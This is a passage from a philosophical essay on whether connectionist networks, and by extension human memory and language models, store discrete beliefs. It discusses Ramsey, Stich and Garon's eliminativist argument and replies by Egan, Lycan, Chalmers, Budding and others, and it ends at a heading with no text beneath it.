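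Because training starts from random weights, two networks trained on exactly the same 16 propositions would normally differ throughout as well. The widespread differences between A and B therefore do not measure what it takes to add one proposition.

"Fish have eggs" is also an unlucky choice. Its predicate code begins with two ones, whereas the other seven predicate codes begin with two zeros, so the two corresponding input units were off throughout Network A's training. Someone could therefore add the new proposition to the finished network by changing only the eight weights that lead from those units. They could always choose weights that make "Fish have eggs" give every hidden unit the same total as "Fish have scales". The network would then answer "true", and its answers to the original 16 propositions would not change. Restoring the eight old weights would remove only the new proposition,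 much as Henry forgets where the keys are and nothing else.

This still falls short of finding the belief that fish have eggs. With those weights, eggs would have the same effect as scales whatever the subject, so the network would also answer "false" to "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs". The eight weights would encode something about the predicate, and they would produce no answer without the rest of the network. The method also would not work for "Dogs have gills", because every input unit active for that proposition is also active for others. But the example does show that distributed storage does not always prevent a network from gaining or losing a single item. How far it does so depends on how much the codes overlap.

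### Which networks the argument covers

Ramsey and colleagues restrict their argument to models that meet three conditions. They accept that the conditions don't draw a sharp line, and are satisfied if a significant class of models meets them.

The argument requires the model to store information in a widely distributed way, meaning that the representation of a particular proposition cannot be isolated within the units, weights and biases. A localist network does not meet this requirement. If one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, a strong positive weight between them can count as the representation of the proposition that dogs have fur. Smolensky had pointed out that when a distributed network fails at its task because it has misrepresented the world, the modeller cannot in general trace the failure to any one state.

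The model's hidden units must also be subsymbolic. Ramsey and colleagues suspect that any model with such units stores information in a widely distributed way.

Finally, the modeller must offer the network as a rival to symbolic models of cognition, not as a way of implementing them. Ramsey and colleagues agree with Smolensky that quantum and classical mechanics are rivals in this sense, but they warn that anyone who relies on his comparison may be assuming from the start that beliefs will survive, since physicists arguably kept the entities of classical mechanics. They think the replacement of caloric theory is the better parallel.

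Much of the argument depends on the condition on storage, under which a network counts as widely distributed only if nobody could isolate the representation of a single proposition in it. Such a network therefore has no separate representations of propositions. This makes that part of the argument very secure, but it also makes it harder to know whether any given network, or any brain, is widely distributed.

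### The causal argument

The main argument starts from the principle of individual efficacy and runs as follows:

1. A belief is a discrete state with a content, and it can help to cause a conclusion or an action on one occasion and be idle on another.
2. In a widely distributed, subsymbolic network, no distinct state or part represents any particular proposition.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped to cause a particular output.
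4. So the network contains nothing that could plausibly be a belief.
5. If human memory is a network of this kind, there are no beliefs.

Network A's design shows what Ramsey and colleagues have in mind. The input "Dogs have fur" activates eight input units. Processing it uses 41 of the network's 73 weights and biases: the 32 weights leading from those units, the weights to the output unit, and all the biases. Each of these 41 is also used for at least one other proposition. "Dogs have paws" also uses 41, of which 33 are the same, and "Fish have scales", which has a different subject and predicate, shares 17 with "Dogs have fur".

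Egan grants that such networks have no separate part for each proposition, but she denies that the representations therefore have no causal role. That would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete structure to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue for that. She compares a state spread over many weights to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The complex chemical structure that makes up the gene is unlikely to figure as such in the laws of biochemistry, but geneticists can still correctly say that the gene causes the disease.

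Egan is right that a state can have effects even if it is spread out. But her example of the sickle cell gene helps less with Clouseau, because the gene has its own stretch of DNA, so a geneticist can distinguish its effects from those of another gene. In Network A, most of the weights involved in one proposition are also involved in the next. If we say that the whole set of weights represents all 16 propositions and causes every answer, we have no more reason to call one stored proposition the cause than any other. To describe Clouseau in common-sense terms, we have to be able to say that his belief about the train had an effect and his belief about the hotel had none.

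Network A is also limited in what it could show about him, whatever its weights are. Its only task is to classify a proposition, given as input, as true or false. It never draws a conclusion from two stored propositions, so it never has to use one set of premises rather than another. Ramsey and colleagues extend their argument from answering questions to making inferences by assuming that a network that made inferences would store its premises in the same way.

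### The argument from projectability

Their other argument does not mention causes. They credit the idea to Jerry Fodor, who was no friend of connectionism. It concerns what believers have in common:

1. Common sense treats "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectable predicate, so the people who satisfy it form a psychological kind.
2. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many other networks, trained on a few more propositions or a few less.
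3. These networks have no projectable feature in common that connectionist theory can describe.
4. So if human memory is a network of this kind, the people who believe that dogs have fur do not form a psychological kind.

Random starting weights may account for many of the differences between A and B, but that strengthens this argument, because it means that networks with the same training can store the same information in different ways. Ramsey and colleagues call the class of networks that store the same information "chaotically disjunctive", meaning that we could specify it only by listing the weights of each network in it.

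All these networks give a high output for "Dogs have fur", but Ramsey and colleagues require a further common feature, because common sense takes the belief to explain that sort of answer. They looked at two small networks and found no such feature, but they didn't prove that none exists, and Smolensky later argued that one does.

Two systems can belong to the same kind even if their underlying machinery differs. Two computers may store a sentence in quite different patterns of memory, but we still say they store the same sentence because they have something in common at the level of the program. The projectability argument therefore depends heavily on the network being a model of cognition itself. If there were a level of description above the weights and activations, the missing common feature might be there.

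### The possibility of a hidden code

Ramsey and colleagues use a similar example to raise an objection to their own argument. A computer running a word-processing program may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. Someone inspecting those addresses would struggle to locate the sentence, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase it and leave the others untouched. The objection is that Network A may also store its propositions separately, in a code that nobody has noticed.

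They concede that this is possible, and that they have no argument that comes close to ruling it out. They also concede that finding such a code would seriously undermine their position. But they think it is up to the critic to show that a hidden code is likely, and that the bare possibility doesn't threaten their argument.

*Connectionism isn't magic*, an early reply, argues that such networks could supplement a theory of cognition built on beliefs and desires instead of competing with it. It also objects that their case relies on the lack of easily identifiable symbols in the network. Difficulty in finding symbols is weak evidence that they are absent, especially when few people have looked. However, a critic who merely says that a code might exist has given no reason to think that there is one, and a search should be feasible in a network with only four hidden units.

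If a search found a code for each proposition in the network that Ramsey and colleagues use as their illustration, that network would turn out never to have met the conditions of their 1990 thesis, because of how they define wide distribution. Their conditional would still be true, but it would be unclear which networks, if any, met its conditions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey argued in 2007 that the earlier paper had not gone far enough, because networks of this sort do not use inner representations at all. If he is right, there is no code to find. But the projectability argument assumes that Networks A and B represent the proposition that dogs have fur, and that becomes doubtful too.

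### From a false theory to no beliefs

At most, the two arguments show that if human memory is such a network, common sense is wrong about what goes on in our heads. Concluding that beliefs do not exist takes a further step, which Ramsey and colleagues called a judgment call. William Lycan, who would keep the word "belief" through very large changes of theory, refuses to take that step.

This disagreement stems from two theories of how words refer. On a description theory, a term like "belief" refers to whatever fits most of the claims in the theory containing it. If nothing fits, the term refers to nothing. On a causal-historical theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made influential, a term refers to whatever people attached it to when they introduced it, and later speakers inherit that reference even if most of what they think about the thing is false. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich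 recalls Kripke's example. Suppose a man called Schmitt actually proved the incompleteness theorem, but someone's only belief about Gödel is that Gödel proved it. On the description theory, this person's word "Gödel" refers to Schmitt, which most philosophers found absurd.

If "belief" works as "Gödel" seems to, it can refer to a network state very unlike what we expected. Lycan pointed out that eliminativists were relying on a description theory of reference, usually without saying so. Stich and his co-authors replied in 1990 that Lycan's view would also imply that phlogiston exists.

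In 1991 Stich called this reply a mistake. He had come to think that there is no correct theory of reference for the terms of a badly mistaken theory. Philosophers test theories of reference against intuitions about cases, so at best such a theory describes the tacit assumptions behind those intuitions. Those assumptions don't seem to settle whether the terms of a badly mistaken theory refer, which the eliminativist needs to know. Stich proposes imagining that the claims of a theory you accept turn out to be false one after another, and asking at each stage whether its central term still refers to anything. He reports that most people who try this lose any clear sense of the answer. So if common sense is as wrong about the mind as eliminativists say, the claim that "believes that p" is true of nobody is probably neither true nor false.

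Stich admits that this is an empirical claim and that he lacks the data to defend it persuasively. Phlogiston is a difficulty for him, since almost everyone now readily says that it does not exist. He might answer that chemists settled on this way of talking even though no fact about reference required it. But then we could presumably settle on a way of talking about beliefs too, and the networks would not determine which one.

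He also argued that a definite answer would be of little interest. The causal chains that link "Rebecca" to his daughter, "water" to water and "quark" to quarks have little in common except that we intuitively accept them all. Many slightly different relations between words and things are possible, and under some of them "believes that p" would apply to plenty of people. He therefore saw little reason to care if "believes that p" applies to no one under the relation we happen to favour.

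Bishop and Stich later generalised the criticism in *The Flight to Reference*. Philosophers often give an account of reference, argue that some expression does or doesn't refer, and then draw a conclusion about what exists. According to Bishop and Stich, such arguments always leave a crucial step undefended. For the eliminativist, that step is the principle that if nothing stands in the chosen relation to the word "belief", there are no beliefs. Most relations between words and things don't support such a principle. Many things exist, for example, that have no picture beside their names in the dictionary. An eliminativist would have to show that reference, as the preferred theory describes it, does support one, and Stich knows of no one who has.

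In his review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Bermúdez reports that Stich names Lycan's point as a reason for his retreat. Bermúdez thinks Stich was probably also influenced by the idea that we understand other people partly by simulating them, because a skill of that kind cannot be false in the way a theory can.

In a later paper Lycan attacks the same step without relying on a theory of reference. He borrows a strategy from G. E. Moore, who answered the denial that material objects exist by pointing out that he had hands. Any argument for eliminativism, Lycan says, must include at least one philosophical premise that leads from scientific findings to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. Such a premise will always be less plausible than the claim that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. Science can overturn common sense, as it did by showing that the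 earth moves, but Lycan does not think that philosophical principles can.

This is a serious problem for anyone who rests the conclusion on a judgment call. It does less to restore what common sense says about Alice and Clouseau. Lycan considers the suggestion that a person who believes something must have an inner state with that content, and he remarks that this allows the state to be "utterly diffuse or distributed". The full set of weights in Network A could then qualify. But it would qualify equally for all 16 propositions, and nothing in that description would allow one of them to be causally active while another was idle.

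Lycan mentions a compromise, using the example of a granite boulder. Physics has shown that the boulder is mostly empty space, yet it is still solid in the ordinary sense that it is hard and has no visible gaps. We now distinguish being solid in that sense from being filled through and through. Science might one day make us draw a similar distinction between a superficial sense of "believe" and a more demanding one, though Lycan thinks no eliminativist argument has yet been good enough to require it. If human memory did turn out to be like Network A, Granny could still believe in the superficial sense that there is a beer under the sofa, even if no separate state of her memory caused her to look for it.

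## Beliefs as passing activation patterns or as lasting dispositions

Some people who heard the argument before its publication thought that Network A does have a separate state for each proposition. They suggested that this state might be the pattern of activity that a proposition produces in the hidden units, or the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues rejected the first because such patterns do not last, and the second because the dispositions cannot act separately.

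### A point in a four-dimensional space

When Network A receives the code for "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). These are presumably hundredths, since activations lie between 0 and 1. The four values specify a point in a four-dimensional space. Gary Cottrell, Adrian Cussins and others suggested that the network encodes each proposition as its own point in this space.

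The suggestion that beliefs are activation patterns has a good deal in its favour. The patterns for two propositions can be quite distinct even though the same weights produce both. A pattern also determines the network's answer, because the four hidden activations are the output unit's only input.

As it stands, though, the suggestion credits the network with too many beliefs. "Dogs have scales" also produces a pattern, and the network answers "false". A pattern could count as a belief only if it led to the answer "true". Writing h for the hidden activations, v for the weights from the hidden units to the output unit, and c for the output unit's bias, an output above 0.9 requires roughly that

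v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + v₄h₄ + c > 2.2

Of the patterns for the sixteen propositions in the training set, only those for the ten true ones meet this condition. A defender could therefore say that the network believes a proposition when its activation pattern is the one for that proposition and meets the condition.

Ramsey and colleagues have a different objection, which this amendment does not answer. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although you may not have thought about it today until now. Lycan had remarked that people have lots of beliefs even when they are asleep. An activation pattern, by contrast, exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and Network A can have only one pattern at a time. If patterns were beliefs, it could never have more than one belief. (A transformer has many activation vectors at once, but they too are temporary.)

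This rules out the idea that all beliefs are activation patterns, but the beliefs a person is using at the moment could still be patterns. Philosophers call these occurrent beliefs. A standing, or dispositional, belief is one a person holds whether or not they are using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently on the rare occasions when the thought comes to mind. The rest of the time he has it only as a standing belief, just as salt is soluble in water even when it is dry.

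If beliefs are dispositions, as Ryle held, a passing thought can show that someone has a belief, but it cannot be the belief. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, also suggests that there are no occurrent beliefs. He considers people who sincerely endorse a claim whenever they think about it, but whose decisions, spontaneous remarks and automatic reactions do not fit it, and he distinguishes what they judge from what they believe. If he is right, an activation pattern could at best be a judgment, and we would have to look for beliefs among the network's lasting states.

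### The disposition to produce the pattern

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the belief that dogs have fur could be Network A's disposition to produce the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) when it receives "Dogs have fur". The network has this disposition whatever it is doing now, just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even when there is no water nearby. Some people added that the disposition might then correspond to the standing belief and the pattern to the occurrent belief.

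The disposition consists in having weights and biases that give the right total at each hidden unit. For this input, each hidden unit adds up eight weights and its own bias. To give activations of 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12, the four totals must be about −1.32, 1.10, 0.99 and −1.99. Many different sets of values for the 32 relevant weights and four hidden biases would give these totals.

Ramsey and colleagues agree that such dispositions last, but deny that they are discrete states that can act independently. They return to Clouseau, who could have reached his conclusion about the butler by either of two routes, or may have reached it some time ago and only be reporting it. When a network is reacting to one proposition and has dispositions to react to two others, they see no obvious way to interpret the claim that one of those two dispositions played a role in the reaction and the other did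 not. They call the dispositions "functionally inseparable".

They do not prove this, but some simple algebra supports it in the case of Network A. Let T be the total that a given hidden unit reaches before squeezing it. Like the total in a network without hidden units, T is the sum of a part for the subject, a part for the predicate and a bias. It follows that

T(dogs, fur) = T(dogs, paws) + T(cats, fur) − T(cats, paws)

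because everything on the right cancels except the part for dogs, the part for fur and one bias. This is true of every hidden unit, whatever its weights are. So if the network's patterns for the three propositions on the right stay the same, its pattern for "Dogs have fur" must stay the same too. Each of the 16 training propositions belongs to at least one set of four like this. Nobody could therefore change one of the 16 dispositions by adjusting the weights and leave the other 15 exactly as they were. (Adding "Fish have eggs" was easier because no other proposition had the same predicate.)

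This result has less to do with distributed storage than one might expect. The equation would also hold if every animal and every feature had its own input unit, because it depends only on propositions sharing their subjects and predicates. It also applies only to exact patterns, so the network might stop accepting "Dogs have fur" while its other patterns shifted slightly without changing any other answer. In common-sense terms, the network would probably have forgotten a single fact.

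Two dispositions can depend on the same underlying structure even though one is exercised without the other. A sugar cube's brittleness and solubility both depend on how its molecules are arranged, yet it can dissolve in a cup of tea without being crushed. Similarly, when Network A receives "Dogs have fur" as input, it exercises its disposition for that proposition but not its disposition for "Fish have gills".

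However, Clouseau's case requires more than this. His belief about the train is supposed to help produce a different belief, that the butler is lying. The nearest thing to an inference in Network A is its answer to "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. The same algebra gives

T(cats, legs) = T(dogs, legs) + T(cats, fur) − T(dogs, fur)

The equation remains true if we replace "fur" with "paws" or "fleas" throughout. We could therefore explain the network's answer that cats have legs equally well by cats' resemblance to dogs in having fur, in having paws or in having fleas. The network adds up the weights for cats and for legs without carrying out any of these calculations as a series of steps, and nothing in that sum favours one of the three explanations. For this network, then, Ramsey and colleagues seem to be right that we cannot single out one stored fact as the one that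 led to the answer.

The suggestion also relies on a very thin notion of disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several dispositions that might go with believing something, including dispositions to assent to it, to be surprised if it turns out false, to accept what one sees follows from it, and to rely on it in one's plans. Network A is disposed only to classify the proposition when someone presents it. Philosophers who identify beliefs with dispositions usually mean the richer set. Many of them would also deny that a belief must be a separate inner state, so they would reject the standard that Ramsey and colleagues apply.

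### Core beliefs and derived beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues look for one kind of state that both lasts and acts separately, but Egan sees no reason why a single kind must do both. She suggests that a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain its standing beliefs, while the current activation pattern in its hidden units explains its occurrent ones. She adds that symbolic (in her term, "classical") theories are unlikely to give a uniform account of the two either.

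The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out the strictest version of a classical theory, on which a person believes something if and only if they stand in the right relation to a mental representation with that meaning. This would seem to require a separate representation for every belief. But if you believe that there are eight planets, you presumably also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody could store a representation for each of these beliefs.

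Classical theorists therefore distinguish core (or explicit) beliefs, which the mind represents, from derived (or tacit) beliefs, which a person is only disposed to form. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the belief that Ronald McDonald, the clown who advertises hamburgers, was not the president of the United States. You have probably never considered this before, but you would have agreed at once if asked.

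Daniel Dennett proposed that a person has a derived belief if they could swiftly work it out from what they explicitly believe. Lycan and Hartry Field pointed out that swiftness is a matter of degree. Someone who knows the multiplication tables may need a minute to see that 391 is 17 times 23, and it's unclear whether they believed this beforehand.

Egan argues that classical theorists also explain many beliefs as dispositions. She says they have not explained how a standing belief comes to play a part in a mental process. If so, it seems unfair to reject connectionist accounts of belief for the same failing.

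This is a good reply for the belief that the number of planets is less than eleven, but it is less persuasive for Clouseau's beliefs. Egan follows Fodor in taking core beliefs to correspond to "episodes in mental processes", and she treats all standing beliefs as derived. But whether a belief is in use is a different question from whether the mind has stored it. A classical model can store the sentence "the morning train is out of service" when Clouseau learns this, leave it unused for a week, and then retrieve it when he thinks about the butler. During that week, the model stores a core belief that is not occurrent. The beliefs about the train, the hotel and Henry's keys are all of this kind, and limited storage space gives classical theorists no reason to treat them as mere dispositions.

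Derived beliefs show that the demand for discreteness cannot apply to everything we believe. A person can't forget that there are fewer than eleven planets while still knowing that there are eight. Moreover, Network A does not store core and derived beliefs differently. It uses the same kind of weights to output "true" for "Cats have fur", which was in its training set, and for "Cats have legs", which was not. One could still call the first a core belief and the second a derived one, but the difference would lie in how the network acquired them.

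### Which beliefs have to be discrete

Henry's case applies the demand for discreteness to standing beliefs. He was not thinking about the keys during his nap, but he lost a belief he would otherwise have remembered when he needed to drive. Network A's dispositions meet this demand poorly if the other patterns must stay exactly as they were, and perhaps less poorly if only the answers must stay the same.

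Occurrent beliefs, those we are using at a given moment, raise fewer difficulties. An activation pattern is a definite state, different propositions can produce different patterns, and each pattern has its own effect on the output. If common sense required only these beliefs to be discrete, activation patterns might well meet that requirement.

Clouseau has standing beliefs that he may or may not use, so his case concerns how standing beliefs become occurrent. Egan offers separate explanations of standing and occurrent beliefs, but the case also requires an explanation of how one standing belief becomes active while another does not.

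A network that worked in several steps might use one belief and not another in reaching a conclusion. Before concluding that the butler is lying, it might produce the pattern for "the morning train is out of service" but never the pattern for "the village hotel is closed". The dispositions to produce these patterns would depend on the same weights, but the network would have exercised only one of them, and it would be natural to say that it reasoned from the fact about the train. This would require discrete patterns but not discrete storage. Network A cannot do this because it goes from input to answer in a single pass. The 1990 reply therefore has less bearing on networks that produce a series of patterns.

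This explanation only works if every belief that has an effect also produces a recognisable pattern. Egan defines an occurrent belief as one that helps cause a particular piece of behaviour, and many such beliefs never come to mind. For example, a woman who reaches for the light switch in her own kitchen relies on a belief about where it is, usually without thinking about it. Her brain might produce a pattern for that belief, or the information might guide her hand directly through the weights, in the way that what Network A learned about dogs and cats affects its answer about cats' legs. In the second case, the belief would have an effect without ever being a pattern, and we would again have to find it among the weights. Psychology and neuroscience would have to establish how often human reasoning works in each way.

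### Chalmers's mapping

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. In a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. Chalmers's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because he has it even when he is asleep. His active judgment that France has won more medals than Australia is occurrent, and he thinks "judgment" may be a better term for this than "occurrent belief".

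This is close to what Block and Jackson's suggestion led to in 1990, but Chalmers has a different purpose. He wants to explain what AI systems do by finding out what they represent and what their goals are, and he allows for generalised attitudes that do not require a mind and that even a thermostat might have. An artificial network could therefore fit his mapping without having beliefs in the ordinary sense, and this would not show that human brains store beliefs in the same way. Chalmers also holds that a connectionist system can have propositional attitudes even if it is not built around them, and cites Ramsey and colleagues as a contrasting view.

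Placing dispositional beliefs in the weights does not identify which weights encode which belief, and Ramsey and colleagues never denied that the weights as a whole hold what a network has learned. A network also could not have separate weights for each belief. Chalmers notes that a system that believes one proposition arguably also has a dispositional belief in every "this or that" proposition that includes it. There are infinitely many of these, so most would have to be derived.

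Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, suggests the same mapping and describes how a stored fact might become active. In his simplified example, a language model that is given the name Michael Jordan activates a feature for him, which is a direction in the space of its activations. Weights connect this feature to another for playing basketball, so activating the first also activates the second. The weights encode this connection even while the model is processing something else. In the simplest case, a single weight could encode it.

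If models do store facts like this, the change from a standing belief to an occurrent one would be much less mysterious than in Network A. But Beckmann points out that the same multiplication by weights can be read either as retrieving stored information or as combining features to detect a pattern. A researcher would need further evidence to show that a particular set of weights stores a fact. Beckmann leaves a careful examination of the mapping to future work.

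It is also unclear which responses a network must be disposed to give before it counts as having a belief. Chalmers discusses research in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave related answers, such as advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed only some of the dispositions we would expect to go with the belief. Chalmers compares cases where a model's verdict depends on the prompt to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person neither definitely believes something nor definitely fails to believe it. People's standing beliefs can also be easier to bring to mind with some prompts than with others, so some dependence on prompts is compatible with believing.

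Language models can also use information that is in neither their weights nor a lasting internal state. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examined how nine models respond to evidence in the text they are given. The models could hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and they computed how much weight to give that evidence by rereading the text each time. Those with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary as much weight as a few dozen individual observations, whether it reported 8 or 64. This information remains available as long as the text does, so it resembles a standing belief in that respect, but it does not clearly fit into Chalmers's division between weights and activations.

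## Explicit, implicit and tacit information in a network

Network A holds the information that dogs have fur in some sense, because it gives the right answer, even though nobody wrote "Dogs have fur" anywhere in it. People also hold information that they have never put into words. De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, gives the example of cyclists, who stay upright by turning the handlebars so that the curvature of their path is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of their speed. Millions of people do this, though hardly any could state the rule.

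De Sousa places such cases between two extremes: a cook following a memorised recipe, who knows the rules and can apply them at will, and a falling stone, which conforms to the laws of motion but knows nothing. The information in Network A's weights might amount to a set of beliefs if it is like the recipe, but it does not if it is like the laws that govern the stone.

### Three styles of representation in a chess program

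In 1982 Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways a system can represent information, and *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) quotes his definitions. Information is explicit if the system contains a physically structured object, such as a formula, that has a meaning and that some mechanism in the system can read. It is implicit if it is "implied logically by something that is stored explicitly". It is tacit if it belongs to the know-how of the system's basic operations.

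A chess program might store a list of where each piece stands, which is explicit information. If this position and the rules of chess together imply that White can force mate in nine moves, the program represents that fact implicitly, even if it never searches far enough to find the mate. The program must also compare numbers to choose a move. The computer's circuits do this directly, without reading instructions for it, so this know-how is tacit.

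Every system needs some tacit know-how, because a system that had to read a rule before it could apply one would never get started. De Sousa illustrates this with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts p, and accepts that if p then q, but will not conclude q until Achilles writes down the rule that permits the step as a further premise. The Tortoise can then demand a rule for using the new premise, and so on forever.

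Implicit information in Dennett's sense is a poor candidate for belief. A player who knows the rules and sees the board does not thereby believe that White can force mate in nine. O'Brien and Opie set this category aside as purely logical, because an implication has no effects until something derives it. They instead use Dennett's term "potentially explicit" for information a system can derive.

Dennett had earlier discussed a remark that a certain chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The program contained no instruction to do this. The tendency came from many instructions with other purposes, and a programmer could not have deleted it without changing how the program played in other ways. The remark was still a good guide to the program's play. If a person played like this, we might say she believed in bringing the queen out early, or we might call it a habit, especially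 if she sincerely advised beginners against it.

### Stored information that is always at work

O'Brien and Opie apply Dennett's terms to networks. A stable activation pattern is explicit, because it is a distinct physical state with one content and its effects on other networks depend on its exact shape. The weights store potentially explicit information, which is everything the network could produce as a pattern given the right input.

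In a conventional computer, potentially explicit information has no effect until the computer derives it and represents it explicitly. In a network, the weights that store information also do the processing. Egan likewise observes that connectionist models lack the classical distinction between processes and the data they operate on. O'Brien and Opie conclude that potentially explicit and tacit information coincide in a network, and that all of it is "causally active whenever that network responds to an input".

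They want to explain consciousness, which they identify with stable activation patterns in the brain, and they attribute unconscious processing to the weights. On this view, the woman who reaches for her light switch without thinking may be relying on weights alone. We would ordinarily say she believes the switch is by the door, so some tacit information seems to count as belief.

But if everything in the weights is active on every occasion, Clouseau's belief about the hotel would have contributed to his conclusion whichever way he reasoned. The weights therefore still don't meet the requirement that beliefs be discrete.

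Their claim about activity is too strong for Network A. Two of its input units are on only for cats, so the eight weights leading from them contribute nothing to an answer about dogs. However, these weights carry whatever distinguishes cats from the other animals, rather than any single fact about cats, so the idle weights do not amount to a belief. The claim better fits networks whose units rarely have an activation of exactly zero.

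### Information that is quick to use

In *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, a commentary on O'Brien and Opie's article, Schröder (1999) objected that explicitness depends on how a system processes a representation as well as on the representation's structure. Along similar lines, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh had suggested in 1990 that we measure how explicit a piece of information is by how much computation a particular system needs to extract it. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but most readers have to work it out from the phrase. The phrase is more explicit for someone who has memorised the powers of 5, because they hardly need to calculate.

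By this measure, much of the information in Network A is highly explicit. The network computes each answer in a single pass, with at most 68 multiplications and five uses of the squeezing function, and it needs no more steps for a new proposition than for one from its training set. The same information is much less explicit when the question is "Which animals have fur?" Network A has no input with that meaning, so someone would have to run it three times and compare the outputs.

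Kirsh's proposal avoids the demand for discreteness, because how quickly a system can use information does not depend on whether it stores each item separately. A card index and a network might be equally fast. For the same reason, the proposal cannot be used to identify which information a system believes. Henry still has his belief about the keys on absent-minded days, when he is slow to use it.

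### One cause behind many answers

A cyclist and a falling stone each conform to a rule, so we need some reason to say that only the cyclist tacitly knows the rule. Neither speed nor constant activity distinguishes the two cases. The philosopher Gareth Evans offered a reason in 1981, and Martin Davies developed it.

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of the language gives the meaning of each sentence separately and needs a hundred axioms. Another needs only 21, one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. The two theories assign the same meanings, so a speaker who understands all the sentences conforms to both. Evans held that the speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory only if, for each name, a single state underlies their understanding of all ten sentences that contain it, and likewise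 for each predicate. The difference would be observable, because an injury that destroyed the state for one name would stop the speaker from understanding any of the ten sentences containing it, whereas a speaker with a separate state for each sentence could lose them one by one.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out Davies's version, which has three conditions. We must be able to describe the system's inputs and outputs as meaning something. Where several steps from input to output follow a common pattern of meaning, a single mechanism must act as a "causal common factor" in all of them. The inputs to those steps must also share some physical property that activates this mechanism.

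Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the last condition. The word "coffee" might produce one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a somewhat different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns would have no common property to trigger the same mechanism. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, he argued that our ordinary view of thoughts, concepts and inference supports the language of thought hypothesis, which conflicts with connectionism.

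### The test applied to Network A

Davies's worry about coffee does not apply to Network A, because Ramsey and colleagues gave "dogs" the same code in every proposition. The network's answers about dogs also have a common cause: the fixed amounts that "dogs" adds to the totals of the four hidden units. Two of the input units that are on for dogs are off for cats and fish. Setting the eight weights from these two units to zero might change any of the answers about dogs but would not change those about cats and fish, which is the pattern of loss that Evans described.

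A common cause can have different effects on different occasions. Suppose "dogs" adds 2 to the total at some hidden unit. This raises the unit's activation from 0.27 to 0.73 if the predicate and the bias together contribute −1, but from 0.73 to 0.95 if they contribute 1.

Network A thus passes a version of Davies's test, but the common cause of its answers about dogs is closer to a concept than to a belief. Unlike a belief, "dogs" cannot be true or false. The network has a similar common cause for its answers about fur, but no separate part for the combination of dogs and fur. Losing the eight weights would be like forgetting what dogs are, whereas Henry forgets one fact. Network A therefore meets a demand for discreteness, but not the one Ramsey and colleagues make.

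The test might also reveal a rule that covers more than one animal, such as the rule that dogs and cats have any feature whose code contains more than two ones. This rule could describe Network A's answers perfectly without explaining them. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) says that, on the standard connectionist view, a theory made up of such rules describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but tacit knowledge of the theory does not cause that behaviour. In the simpler network with only two hidden units, one unit produces all the "true" answers about dogs and cats. Switching off that unit would remove all these answers together, so that network would tacitly know the rule. Network A has four hidden units, and training may have distributed the production of these answers among them differently.

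Davies's test cannot determine whether Network A has a separate state for "Dogs have fur". The test is for a common cause of several responses, and Network A has only one response to this proposition. A system would have to use the fact in several ways before we could ask whether a single structure caused them all.

Language models use facts in several ways, and Budding argues that some of them probably have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Davies requires an identical property, but she requires only that inputs with similar meanings have similar codes. Her main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower. Such edits usually changed the answers to paraphrased questions too and left most unrelated answers alone, as we would expect if the model used one structure for all its answers about a fact. Such a structure would be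 much closer to a discrete belief than anything in Network A.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or disturbed other facts, and Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. The second finding is more damaging because it means that a successful edit does not show where the model had stored the fact. The gaps in the Eiffel Tower edit suggest that even a real common cause may affect fewer answers than we would expect a belief to affect.

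### Why tacit knowledge may not be belief

Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, and Evans denied that it is belief. He compared a person with a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food, whereas a person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else they believe and want.

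This contrast fits ordinary judgments fairly well. The woman who reaches for the light switch can also tell a guest where it is, or send an electrician to the right wall. The cyclist can use the rule about curvature only to ride. Network A can use the information that dogs have fur only to classify one proposition, so by Evans's standard it does not believe that dogs have fur, however it stores the information. But the standard concerns how many uses a state has, and a larger network might use its information in many ways while still storing it all in the same weights.

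### Structures shaped by learning

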